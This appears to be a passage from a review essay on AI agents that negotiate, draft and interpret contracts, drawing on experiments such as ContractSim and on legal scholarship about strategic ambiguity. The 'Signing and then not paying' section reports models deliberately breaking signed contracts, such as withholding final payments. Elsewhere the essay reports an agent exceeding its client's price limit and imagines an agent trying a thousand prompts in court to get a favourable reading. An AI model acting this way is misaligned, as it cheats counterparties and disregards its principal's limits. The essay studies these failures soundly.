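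Net of the cost of delay, the agents kept only 66% of the surplus, compared with 96% in the benchmark. This gap is less alarming than it looks, because agents exchange offers in seconds and a hospital does not lose a tenth of a deal's value in that time. Liang and Xu call the figure a stress test.

Stronger models did capture more of the available surplus. The oldest and weakest group captured 91.0%, the middle group 96.4% and the flagships 98.9%. Individual models ranged from 84.6% for GPT-4o-mini to 99.8% for Gemini-3-Pro. The game has only two terms, and the best models have almost nothing left to gain in it.

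Job offers leave more room for improvement because they involve more issues. In PieArena, 23 pairs of business-school students negotiated a job offer at the end of a negotiation course, and models negotiated the same case against themselves. Some models also had a planning aid that prompted them to track what each side wanted and set goals for the next round. The table gives the average share of the possible surplus that each pair captured.

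| On both sides | Without planning aid | With planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 94% |
| Students | 87% | – |
| Grok-3 | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75% | 86% |

The planning aid helped the weaker models most, and no model that used it did significantly worse than the students. GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower than the older GPT-5, so a newer release does not always create more value.

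When students bargained against GPT-5, the result depended on the task. In a negotiation over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus. The students were always the sellers, so some of GPT-5's advantage may have come from being the buyer. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students, who had just been coached on this type of case, took 54% against GPT-5 with the planning aid, which was not statistically different from an equal split.

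Once both sides have good models, an upgrade mostly changes the split. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the cheaper GPT-5-mini in every combination. Mixed pairs captured 96.8% of the available surplus, and matched pairs captured 96.1%. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, the buyer got 42% of the surplus. A buyer who alone switched to GPT-5.2 got 52%. If the seller also switched, the buyer's share fell to 38%, below the original 42%. Switching back alone would reduce it further, to 35%. As in the contest model, each side has a reason to upgrade whatever the other does.

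The effect of a mismatch between agents varies widely across studies. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes retail purchase experiments in which buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, a buyer's share of the surplus ranged from 12% to 62% depending on the two models. Part of the gap arises because the first result is a percentage of the price and the second is a percentage of the surplus. If a seller will accept $900 for a phone and the buyer will pay $1,000, an extra $18 is 2% of a $900 price but 18% of the $100 surplus.

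A weak agent can do more harm by ignoring its instructions. In one of the retail negotiations, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, by contrast, models broke their price limits in fewer than 1% of negotiations where a worthwhile deal existed. The prompt in that tournament made each agent recall its limit and calculate its gain before deciding, which may account for some of the difference.

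Most of the loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's study came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering. One party made a loss in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's, compared with 3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, an older model that does reason. Newer models have replaced the two that do not reason, and a firm that still uses one of them can have ordinary software check every deal against a limit before anyone signs.

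*LLM Rationalis?*, by contrast, compares four models with human negotiators and finds that stronger models did not bargain better. The models made extreme offers and stuck to fixed targets even when their bargaining position changed, while people adapted. The studies may disagree because they measure different skills. An agent can get better at finding a worthwhile deal without getting better at judging how strong its position is. Liang and Xu's results are consistent with both findings, because their agents reached nearly efficient contracts but adjusted too little to differences in patience. In equilibrium, the buyer's share would have ranged from about 13% to 91%, but it ranged only from 40% to 71%.

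### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent given the other side's priorities should be able to offer what that side values most and ask for something in return. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this at the software company Salesforce. They had two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour, warranty and servicing. In some trials, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 trials.

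The scores below run from 0, where a party might as well walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Sellers who knew what the buyer wanted got worse deals than sellers who didn't. In their written reasoning, they identified the buyer's priorities early and mostly correctly, but they then conceded them without asking for enough in return. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or servicing, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared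 about price.

The table may make the seller's knowledge look better for the pair than it was. Its scores may cover only completed deals, as those in the second experiment do. If so, counting failed negotiations as zero gives a combined score of 0.95 when neither side is informed and 0.87 when only the seller is. But the failure rates are uncertain, because uninformed agents with the same instructions failed to agree in 13% of trials in the first experiment and 5% in the second.

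When both sides knew each other's priorities, the average distance between their deals and the nearest efficient contract fell from 0.084 to 0.053 on the same scale. So each side could benefit if the other is informed, but neither has much reason to go first if its own agent will waste what it learns. An agent that makes concessions without asking for anything in return is also very unlike the hard bargainer assumed in the case for escalation.

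In the second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem by having each agent state, before every offer, what it would give and what it wanted in return. Individual offers looked more sensible, but the deals got no closer to efficient terms. Among informed agents, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. In one example, the buyer and the seller each proposed a reasonable package, but the two packages conflicted.

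PieArena's planning aid did help weaker models, perhaps because it required more than a single trade. Agents had to keep a running record of both sides' interests and plan each round. The two studies also used different models. Soft selling may be partly a trait of the Qwen family, since Qwen3-Max also gave away most of the surplus as a seller in Liang and Xu's study. But Cosentino and colleagues also repeated their experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

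### Model or prompt

The MIT competition suggests that the prompt matters a great deal, since participants competed by writing better ones. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents traded books for the company's employees, found that the choice of model made more difference than the instructions. Liang and Xu compared the effects of four factors: the model's strength, the agents' patience, who made the first offer and whether demand was high. Their results suggest that both the model and the prompt can matter, but for different outcomes. The model's strength accounted for 66% of the variation these factors explained in the size of the surplus, but only 8% in how the surplus was divided. Patience, which the prompt sets, accounted for 7% and 90% respectively.

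Outcomes were less predictable than a reader might infer from those percentages. Together, the four factors explained only 7% of the variation in the size of the surplus and 15% of the variation in its division. Some of the rest came from differences between providers, and some from chance, because a language model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. A hospital that negotiates thousands of purchases a year can expect a better model or prompt to improve its deals on average, but one with a single large contract could choose both well and still get a poor deal.

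## Experiments in which AI agents write the contract

In those experiments the researchers chose the issues, so an agent that foresaw a risk could not add a clause about it. In ContractSim, a test by Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, agents acting as a customer and a caterer negotiate and write their own contract in ordinary prose. They then carry it out over eleven weeks in which ingredients change price, spoil or fail to arrive.

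### From prose to numbers

The customer has $200 to spend and needs at least one pizza, one pasta and one soup in each of five delivery weeks. It pays in the other six weeks. The caterer cooks with mozzarella, basil and tomatoes, and starts with $20 or $40. Sajja and colleagues used six settings, combining no, low or high uncertainty with dishes worth less or more to the customer. In the most uncertain settings, each ingredient's price takes one of two values at random every delivery week. An order for six units brings in three to six, but the caterer pays for all six, and up to two units of each leftover ingredient spoil before the next order. Only the caterer knows these odds.

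The agents have 50 rounds to agree. The contract can include any terms, as long as it states the price of each dish, the quantities for every delivery week and the amount of every payment. After signing, the agents can't talk to each other, renegotiate or get a refund.

Another language model then translates the signed text into prices, quantities, payments and up to four contingency clauses:

- Under substitution, the caterer can replace one missing pizza with two pastas or four soups, once it has delivered the minimum of each dish.
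- Under payment deduction, the customer takes the price of any missing dishes off its next payment.
- Under rollover, the caterer makes up the missing dishes in the next delivery week.
- Under termination, which game theorists call a grim trigger, either side can stop performing for good once the other has broken the contract.

The translator leaves a term blank if the text is missing or ambiguous, and ignores any other kind of contingency clause. Sajja and colleagues checked all the final contracts by hand and found no translation errors and no terms the translator couldn't handle.

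A program then uses the translated terms to find the caterer's best plan for ordering ingredients. From this it calculates the chance that a caterer who tries to fulfil the whole contract will succeed, and what each side can expect to gain if both keep to the terms. Sajja and colleagues treat a contract as reliable if the caterer's chance of success is at least 95%.

They compare the agents with two artificial negotiators. The first is completely honest. Both sides reveal everything they know, and a computer searches for the contract that is best for one side while still giving the other a set amount. Repeating the search for different amounts traces out the efficient terms. Negotiators with private information generally can't do this well, as Myerson and Satterthwaite proved. The second negotiator keeps its information to itself and lowers its demands as the deadline approaches. Its target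 at any moment is

opening target − (opening target − outside option) × (share of time used)^(1/5)

The agent concedes early, lowering its target 63% of the way to its outside option in the first tenth of the negotiating time. It accepts any offer that meets its current target, and otherwise proposes a random variation on the other side's last offer.

### Good terms until something can go wrong

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in every pairing, three times in each setting. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in a contract, about the same rate as Liang and Xu found when agents bargained over only a quantity and a payment. Without uncertainty, the contracts were close to efficient.

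In four of the six settings, all nine pairings produced contracts that, on average, left both sides at least as well off as no deal. Under high uncertainty, seven pairings did so when the dishes were worth more to the customer, and only three did when the dishes were worth less.

Part of the reason is that the harshest setting leaves very little surplus to share. To cook one of each dish, the caterer needs two units of each ingredient. Without uncertainty, these cost $8, and the customer values the dishes at $21. With high uncertainty, the caterer has to order four units of each ingredient to be sure of getting two, which costs $24 at average prices. Leftovers make later weeks cheaper, but a price that would suit both sides without uncertainty can easily leave one of them worse off.

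Deals that benefit both sides still exist in that setting, because the second artificial negotiator finds some without sharing private information. But the comparison favors this negotiator, because Sajja and colleagues ran it with many outside options and plotted only its best reliable contracts, whereas each result for a pair of language models is the average of three ordinary negotiations.

Across all settings, 15.1% of contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal, and 22.6% fell short of the 95% standard for reliability. Agents playing the caterer passed over a better offer from the customer in 14% to 32% of their deals, depending on the model. Between 11% and 31% of their proposals contained faulty arithmetic or exceeded the customer's budget, compared with at most 4% of customers' proposals. Most of the rejected proposals were over budget, and the caterer did not know the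 budget, so many were not really mistakes.

None of the 159 contracts contained a clause on substitution, deduction or rollover. Sajja and colleagues did not include termination clauses in this count. The three missing kinds of clause would have been worth having, because the best contracts with them gave the two sides more, at the same reliability, than the best contracts without them. When Sajja and colleagues told both agents to be wary of default and to consider contingency clauses, the agents wrote significantly more of them. But the contracts became hardly any more complete or reliable, contrary to what contract theory predicts.

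The way ContractSim measures completeness may explain much of this. It takes the chance that the contract is still unbroken after each delivery and averages it over the five deliveries. If the chance is 98% after the first delivery and falls by two points each time, to 90%, completeness is 94%. The agents' contracts already averaged 93.8% without any prompting, because they mostly promised quantities that the caterer could deliver. That left little to gain. (In the usual sense of the word, a contract that demands the impossible can still be complete, but it would score badly here.)

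The clauses also excuse only limited shortfalls. Rollover covers at most two missing units of each dish, and neither rollover nor deduction covers two bad weeks in a row. The prompt may have directed attention to the wrong risk, because it warned the customer only about default by the caterer. The obvious protection against default is a termination clause, but adding one changes nothing because the program assumes a right to terminate in every contract.

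When a clause is added, the price may also have to change. Sajja and colleagues added a payment-deduction clause to each of 30 contracts of their own without changing any other term, and nine of the contracts then failed to benefit both sides. The port clause in the glove contract needed a price change for the same reason.

### Signing and then not paying

To study how models carry out contracts separately from how they negotiate them, Sajja and colleagues generated 180 contracts by computer, some easy to fulfil and some hard. Each model then carried out these contracts with a program that kept to each one until the model broke it. In the table, the customer's result is its remaining money plus the value of the dishes it received. A customer with no deal would have $200.

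| | Broke the contract first as customer | Customer's result | Broke the contract first as caterer | Caterer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | $347 | 42% | $54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | $356 | 16% | $41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | $366 | 29% | $55 |
| Program that keeps to the contract | 0% | $344 | 3% | $49 |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically waited for the last dishes to arrive, then withheld the final payment. The models kept breaking contracts even when the terms were easy to fulfil, and adding contingency clauses made no real difference.

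Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' reasoning and classified 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of caterers'. Two-thirds of Gemini 3.6 Flash's breaches as a caterer came from poor planning, such as running out of ingredients. These classifications are less certain for GPT-5.6 Sol, because 63 of its 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning.

The agents were prompted to maximise their own gain, and customers faced no penalty in the game for withholding the last payment. Some of the contracts also gave the caterer a strong reason to stop delivering. In one that Sajja and colleagues print in full, the customer pays $130 of the $180 total before the second delivery. The four remaining deliveries bring in only $50 but need about $96 of ingredients at average prices, even if nothing goes missing. A careful customer would refuse to pay so much in advance.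 The breach rates therefore show how these models behave when breaking a contract is profitable, and they may be higher than they would be under contracts that agents had negotiated themselves.

Sajja and colleagues found that a single added instruction greatly reduced breaches. They tried telling the models not to break the contract first, and tried telling them that the game was repeated and a breach might lose them future contracts. Breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, and the gains from breaking contracts fell too. With both instructions, customers' results fell towards those of the program that keeps its contracts, and caterers' profits fell well below the program's. Gemini 3.6 Flash still beat the program as a customer, but only because it kept breaking some contracts.

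In theory, even a modest prospect of repeat business should keep a rational agent honest. Sajja and colleagues show that an agent does best to comply if it values each future contract, relative to the one before, at no less than

(T − R) / (T − P)

where T is its result when it alone breaks the contract, R its result when both sides comply, and P its result when both break it. Using GPT-5.6 Sol's result as a customer for T, this is (366 − 344) / (366 − 200), or about 13%. A hospital that reorders gloves every year should easily pass that threshold, provided that the supplier notices the breach and refuses to deal with it again.

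The story also affected how often a model broke contracts. Sajja and colleagues retold the same game as a hotel hiring cleaners and as a start-up renting computing power, changing only the names and the scale of the money. Averaged over both roles and three kinds of counterpart, Claude Opus 5 was the first to break the contract in 32% of the catering deals, 44% of the cleaning deals and 57% of the computing deals. Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate stayed between 23% and 27%. A company that tests its agent on one kind of deal may therefore learn less than it expects about how the agent will behave in another.

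### Whether the agents had any reason to add clauses

Without prompting, the agents wrote too few contingency clauses, whereas the argument for escalation implies they would write too many. Only the caterer knew how often ingredients would go missing, so it had an obvious reason to ask for rollover, but it never got a rollover clause into a contract without a prompt.

But the game offered little reward for the clauses that lawyers fight over. No court interpreted the contract, so a party gained nothing by hiding an exception deep in the text. A wronged party could stop performing but could not sue. There was also hardly any disputed sum to win, unlike in the contest model.

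The instructions probably also mattered. They listed the prices, quantities and payments every contract had to state, and the agents may have taken the list as complete. The agents also started from a blank page, whereas a company's lawyers usually start from a template that already covers strikes, storms and late payment. A single sentence about default made the agents write more clauses, and a company would probably give its contracting agent a much longer list of risks. ContractSim is therefore good evidence that current models don't add contingencies unprompted, but weak evidence about what two agents with legal instructions would do to each other's drafts.

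Nobody seems to have published a direct test in which two models take turns revising a real contract, each for its own client, while researchers count the words and clauses in every draft. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey, covers systems that review and draft contracts, including one that applies principles of fairness to two-party agreements, but building such a system is different from measuring what happens when each side uses one.

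In the closest experiment, from *RCBSF* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three agents revised a contract, but nobody represented the other party. One agent listed the risks, a second rewrote the text and a third checked the result. Together they resolved 84% of the known risks, as scored by another model. A single agent that kept revising its own work resolved 80%, and one that made a single attempt resolved 71%.

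But a risk to the hospital is often a protection for the supplier, as with a clause that excuses late delivery. If two companies ran systems like this against each other, each might treat the other's protections as risks to remove, and the draft could grow with every exchange. The system of Xu and colleagues has one safeguard against this, a penalty for listing more risks than a fixed budget allows.

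*Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a tool with nearly the opposite aim. It finds clauses the other side may reject and uses a database of earlier revisions to rewrite them so that acceptance is more likely. Two agents built this way would probably settle quickly on wording that both sides had accepted before. Whether contracts get longer may therefore depend more on what developers reward the models for than on how capable the models are.

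An agent may also push harder for some clients than for others. For *Artificial Incompetence?*, a note in the *Southern California Law Review*, a law student had ChatGPT advise invented clients on a standard commercial lease. It recommended renegotiation less often, and to a smaller degree, for individuals than for companies and nonprofits. If a landlord's company and a self-employed tenant both relied on ChatGPT, the landlord might end up with most of the new clauses.

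### What models leave out when they draft alone

AI models showed a similar tendency to leave out exceptions in tests of single clauses. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four small, cheap models write nearly 9,000 clauses of 22 types, for deals with businesses, consumers and governments. A panel of three models scored each clause from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (highly dangerous) on nine qualities, including enforceability, completeness and how it allocated risk. The worst of the nine scores became the clause's overall score.

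| Overall score | Share of clauses |
|---|---|
| 1: ready to use | 23.9% |
| 2: generally safe | 16.8% |
| 3: ambiguous or risky | 36.3% |
| 4: problematic or possibly unenforceable | 22.9% |
| 5: highly dangerous | under 0.1% |

The clauses usually looked professional, but some left out important terms. One capped the provider's liability at the fees the customer had paid, with no exception for fraud or leaks of confidential information. Another required "commercially reasonable safeguards" for customer data but didn't set a security standard or require the provider to report a breach. A third stated that the parties would resolve disputes "appropriately" but named no court, governing law or arbitrator.

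These results are consistent with ContractSim, since a missing exception is much like a missing contingency clause. The vague wording is a separate problem, which moves costs from drafting to any later dispute.

The scoring was strict. A clause with a 90% chance of passing on each of the nine qualities would pass on all nine only 39% of the time, if the flaws were independent. Requiring all nine is reasonable because one fatal flaw can make an otherwise polished clause useless, but it makes the totals look worse than an average would. People checked only about a tenth of the clauses. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also among the models tested, but it did not obviously benefit, since it had the most clauses in the two worst categories (28%). GPT-5.4 Nano had the fewest (13%). Larger models would probably do better, and a company with an important contract has little reason to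 save money by using a small one.

Many of the defects also favoured one side. In consumer contracts, which had the largest share of problematic clauses, models tended to shift too much risk onto the customer. One clause said that the provider "shall not be liable for any damages under any circumstances". The customer's agent would presumably strike that out, so having agents on both sides could correct some of the mistakes that models make when drafting alone, though it would take at least one more round of changes.

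Mik (2026), in *Contractual Deepfakes*, argues that language models can only produce text that looks like a contract, because they repeat common wording without being able to reason about the deal. That is hard to reconcile with the near-efficient catering contracts, which required the agents to work out quantities and payments that no template contains. Mik argues more convincingly that nobody can run a contract before signing it, the way a programmer can run software before releasing it. ContractSim comes close to this for a simple supply deal, and the hospital could likewise test a draft glove contract against thousands of simulated port closures. A phrase like "reasonable efforts" would be harder to test, because the result would depend on how a judge reads it.

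Models may be better at finding gaps in an existing draft than at avoiding them in a new one. *LawFlow* (2025) compared models with law students on the legal work of setting up a business. A model reviewing an agreement found that it gave the owners first refusal on a sale without explaining how to value what was for sale. A legal expert agreed that this could cause disputes, and the model also found no explicit terms for resolving them. The expert compared only two model-written agreements with students' work and preferred one of them, partly because it was more complete, so models don't always leave out more than people do. But if models are better at reviewing than drafting, contracts between AI agents may grow mainly through review, with each agent sending a fairly thin draft and the other returning it with a list of missing clauses.

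## Experiments on contract gaps and what they mean for deliberate ambiguity

An agent's list of missing clauses in a draft may include some that the parties left out on purpose. Filling those gaps can prevent a deal or make it work less well. Whether AI agents will lead to more or less strategic ambiguity depends on why the parties want it and how easily both sides can predict how a court will interpret a gap.

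### Reasons to leave a term open

Sometimes the parties would lose the whole deal if they insisted on settling one term. Say the hospital and its glove supplier have agreed on price and quantity, but the hospital wants 90 days to pay and the supplier wants its money in 30. They sign anyway and leave the payment date "to be agreed". Ben-Shahar (2004) explains in *Agreeing to Disagree* why this can be sensible. Neither side can now reopen the price, so the supplier can start buying stock, and they may find it easier to agree on a date once they have more to lose. Until then, each side can reject any date it dislikes.

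A court can remove that veto by filling the gap. If both sides know a judge would choose 60 days, leaving the date blank is the same as agreeing on 60 days. A side that can't accept 60 has to argue over the date now or walk away. Ben-Shahar therefore proposes that whoever sues should have to accept the other side's preferred term. If a landlord and a tenant leave the rent open and similar properties rent for $3,000 to $5,000 a month, the tenant could enforce the lease only at $5,000, and the landlord only at $3,000. Likewise, the hospital could enforce the glove contract if it paid within 30 days, and the supplier could enforce it if it waited 90 days for payment.

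Some disagreements might disappear when both sides use AI. Ben-Shahar draws on a theorem by Robert Aumann, which implies that two rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's current opinions can't keep disagreeing about how likely something is. Two agents that run on the same model probably come closer to meeting these conditions than two human negotiators, so they might agree quickly on the chance of a port closure. They would still disagree about the payment date, because each side wants the money.

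Parties also use vague terms to preserve arguments they can make later. *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) studies the material adverse change clauses in acquisitions, which govern when the buyer may back out. Few deals include a numerical test for this, although lawyers predicted more precise clauses after the attacks of September 2001 and again after the 2008 financial crisis. Drafting costs can't explain why, because such a test would be cheap to write. One $2.65 billion deal, for example, required the target company to earn at least $255 million in a year, before interest, tax and similar items.

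Choi and Triantis review several other explanations for vague terms. Each side may want room to argue about whether an event counts, for leverage if the market turns. A negotiator who proposes a precise trigger may also reveal that it expects trouble. And some dealmakers will not bear the consequences of vagueness, such as bankers who earn their fee only if the parties sign, or managers who expect to have changed jobs before any dispute. AI agents could weaken the last two explanations. If an agent asks every supplier about strikes, the question doesn't signal that it expects one, and agents don't change jobs as managers do. But a principal that judges its agent by the number of deals it closes would give it the same incentive as the bankers.

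Choi and Triantis add another explanation, that the cost of going to court can be useful. Suppose the hospital may cancel if the quality of the gloves "materially declines", and it cancels halfway through the year, so the supplier loses $60,000 in profit. The supplier knows whether quality really fell, but the hospital can't be sure. A court would decide correctly three times in four. The last two columns show a supplier's expected gain from suing.

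| Cost of suing | Most the supplier can win | If quality held up | If quality fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $60,000 | +$25,000 | −$5,000 |
| $2,000 | $60,000 | +$43,000 | +$13,000 |
| $2,000 | $6,000 | +$2,500 | −$500 |

Under the vague clause, when suing costs $20,000, only a supplier with good gloves sues, so a lawsuit is a sign of quality. A fixed limit, such as 2% of boxes failing inspection, would be cheaper to apply, but the hospital could use it to drop a good supplier after one unlucky batch. If AI cuts the cost of suing to $2,000, suppliers with bad gloves sue too, and a lawsuit no longer indicates quality. The parties can deter those suppliers again by capping damages, as in the last row, but a supplier that the hospital wrongly dropped would recover only a tenth of its loss.

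In Scott and Triantis's trade-off between drafting costs and dispute costs, by contrast, cheaper disputes make vague terms more attractive. AI could therefore make contracts vaguer where the parties wanted to save on drafting, and less vague where they relied on the cost of a lawsuit to deter each other from cheating.

A third reason applies when a court can't verify everything that matters. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that in that case it is often best to leave out some things a court could verify. Rasmusen explains that the gap gives a party something to threaten if the other side behaves badly. The hospital may care about how the gloves feel after two hours of surgery, which it would struggle to prove in court. If they disappoint, it can order fewer next month, unless the contract commits it to 5,000 boxes a month.

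Erkal, Wu and Roe (2014), in *Strategic Incomplete Contracts*, tested this idea in a laboratory with people who played buyers and sellers. A buyer could write a quality level into the contract, and a computer would enforce it. When the computer could enforce any level, 81% of trades used complete contracts. In another version, it could enforce only some levels, none close to the ideal. When pairs in that version had an 80% chance of trading again after each round, about 65% of trades used contracts that left quality out, even though including an enforceable level cost nothing. When the chance was only 50%, most trades still used complete contracts.

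This kind of silence can benefit both sides, so it is not escalation, and cheaper drafting does not remove the reason for it. A reviewing agent could do harm here by "fixing" the missing quantity and so removing the hospital's threat. (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's reason for silence, that a clause about one event can cause a quarrel about another, also holds when drafting is free.)

The *Rational Contract Design* article mentioned earlier includes a flow chart for drafters, *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* (Thomas, 2023). The first question is whether a vague term would give the drafter a material strategic advantage. If so, the drafter should use one and skip the remaining questions. The second is whether a precise term would reveal confidential information or send a bad signal. The cost of drafting comes fourth. An AI agent that followed the chart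 would therefore write many of the same vague terms as a lawyer, however cheap precise terms became to draft.

### Guessing a hidden term

Leaving a term out of a contract in order to argue about it later is useful only if nobody can be sure how a court will fill the gap. Legal scholars have generally assumed that judges get little help from the rest of the contract and have to fall back on custom, policy or instinct. Arbel and Hoffman tested that assumption in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026). They took three real contracts from court files, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, and invented a dispute that the clause would have settled. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four possible outcomes, with the hidden clause determining which was correct.

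In the invented dispute over the first contract, a rapper fell and had to cancel a concert that a talent agency had arranged. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission unless the agency's own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. The second contract concerned a law firm's fee when its client settles a case alone. In the third, a tea company predicted it would need more bottles and the manufacturer made them, but the tea company refused to take them.

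The 465 members of the public in the study were right 55% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The 48 lawyers and judges scored 59%, a difference that could be due to chance. Six language models averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. A follow-up question asked about the details of the hidden clause, such as when the agency would lose its commission. About 26% of people got both questions right, compared with 54% of the models' attempts.

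The averages combine very different results from the three contracts. On the bottle contract, the models did no better than the public. The hidden clause let the manufacturer charge either the current market price or the cost of materials plus storage. In 84 attempts, a model correctly said that the tea company had to pay but never gave the right price. In 81 of them, it chose the price listed in the first section of the contract.

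Without the contract's text, the models still scored 68% when given only its title and a description of the dispute. Removing the text made no significant difference in the fee and bottle disputes, but it reduced their score almost to chance in the rapper's case. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract.

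They then repeated the test with 119 commercial contracts, most of them from 2026, and the same six models. The models recovered the hidden clause 87% of the time, but their accuracy depended heavily on how standard the clause was.

| Hidden clause | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|
| In a promissory note | 98% |
| In a credit facility | 95% |
| In an employment agreement | 76% |
| On indemnification (who covers whose losses) | 61% |
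| Follows the usual market or legal rule | 93.6% |
| Reverses the usual rule | 59.8% |

Another model sorted the clauses for the last two rows, so those figures are approximate. They imply that about four in five of the hidden clauses were conventional, and a sample with more unusual terms would have produced a lower average. Arbel and Hoffman note that even 60% is higher than the score of any group of people they tested. But those people saw only the first three contracts, so nobody knows how lawyers would have done on the unusual terms in the other 119.

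Unusual terms matter most here because they are often the ones a party has paid for. A model could probably guess that a supply contract gives the hospital some time to pay, but it might well miss a clause that makes the supplier cover the local distributor's higher price when the port closes.

Asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems. All six models missed the same five contracts, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. One of the five was a licence that let its holder pass the rights on to anyone without the owner's consent, the reverse of normal practice. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the chance of all six missing even one contract in common would have been about 1 in 2,000.

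### Whether to trust the readings

Arbel and Hoffman had already argued in 2024 that judges could use language models to interpret contracts. The legal scholars Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein objected, in a passage Arbel and Hoffman quote, that no experiment could show such readings to be correct, because legal meaning has no "accessible source of ground truth". The hidden clause is a good answer to this objection, at least for terms the parties agreed on and wrote down.

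It is a weaker answer for terms that nobody ever wrote, because a clause that a researcher hides leaves traces elsewhere in the contract. Another section of the rapper's contract, for instance, said that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. A real gap might leave no such clue. Arbel and Hoffman reply that drafters tend to allocate risk consistently, so the written terms should still be some evidence about the unwritten ones. That seems plausible for terms the parties forgot, but their experiment does not test it. Arbel and Hoffman accept that there is no shared intention to recover where the parties stayed silent because they disagreed.

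Another critic, Jonathan Choi (not the Choi who wrote with Triantis), argues that models' legal judgments change with the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. Arbel and Hoffman reanalyzed his figures for GPT-4.1, which judged five disputes under 2,000 rewordings each. By their calculation, rewording changed the verdict at most 3% of the time in two of the disputes, but between 28% and 52% in two others. They note that people disagree with each other too. On one set of questions in Choi's data, a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points away from the average human answer, and the models' answers were 20 to 24 points away. This suggests that models are about as erratic as individual people, so a party whose case depends on one reading would still be taking a risk.

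The hidden-term experiment addresses this only in part. Arbel and Hoffman shuffled the order of the answers, and the models mostly agreed, but nobody was trying to word the question to suit one side. In a lawsuit, the hospital's agent could try a thousand prompts and submit the one with the best result. Arbel and Hoffman would make each side disclose its model, version, prompt and settings, so that the other could repeat the test and run its own. That would expose a loaded question, but it wouldn't show how many prompts the hospital had discarded. A judge could also demand results for a range of prompts, which would help more.

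In *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*, an episode of the podcast AI and the Future of Law, Hoffman says that judges also ask how they would explain a model's answer. Accuracy scores do not remove this worry, which is smaller with a dictionary because the judge can at least cite the page.

Arbel and Hoffman themselves raise the limit that matters most for two-sided delegation. Their method works because people made the bargain, and those people's trade-offs show up throughout the text. If two AI agents wrote the contract, a model might predict a missing clause just as well, but the prediction would no longer be evidence of what any person wanted. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts might look instead at the instructions each principal gave its agent. In the glove case, a judge would then compare two prompts, and quite possibly neither would mention the port.

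### Naming the model in the contract

The parties could avoid some of these problems by including the "Choice of Model" clause that Arbel and Hoffman propose, which names a model, a version and a procedure for settling what an omitted or ambiguous term means. Contracts already specify which state's law applies and which court will hear a dispute, and some name a dictionary. The clause would stop either side from choosing a favorable model after a dispute begins. It would also give courts a reason to follow the model's reading even when AI agents wrote the contract, because the parties agreed to use that model.

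The larger effect would come before anyone signs. If courts enforced such clauses, both sides could ask the named model how it would read each silence. Suppose the glove contract doesn't say whether a forecast counts as an order, and the model predicts that the hospital must pay for any extra boxes the supplier makes in response to one. The hospital then has three options:

- It can accept the prediction and leave the contract as it is. Arbel and Hoffman call this endorsement, and the silence then works much like a written term.
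- It can object, and the two sides can negotiate a line saying that forecasts are not orders.
- It can dislike the prediction but say nothing, because raising the issue might cost it the deal. The silence is then strategic.

Arbel and Hoffman expect contracts to have fewer gaps, and most of the remaining ones to be deliberate.

Contracts could get longer, because the agents would add a clause wherever one side disliked the model's prediction, or shorter, because they could delete every clause that the model would supply anyway. On the podcast, Hoffman describes an extreme version of the shorter contract, in which the parties write a brief, informal agreement and name a model as its "compiler" to generate the missing terms whenever a dispute arises. He doubts that this will happen, but it is one of the few ways in which AI on both sides could make contracts much shorter without leaving more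 unsettled.

This has the same drawback that Ben-Shahar identified in predictable courts. If both sides know that the model will read a blank payment date as 30 days, the hospital can no longer sign and hope to get 90. Arbel and Hoffman accept that strategic silences may need different treatment from endorsed ones, and cite Ben-Shahar's rule as one possibility. But a court would first have to work out whether a silence was strategic or endorsed. They suggest checking the drafting records for which models the parties used, what those models predicted and whether anyone raised the issue. That would add to discovery and give each party a reason to have its agent record an objection to every silence the party might later regret.

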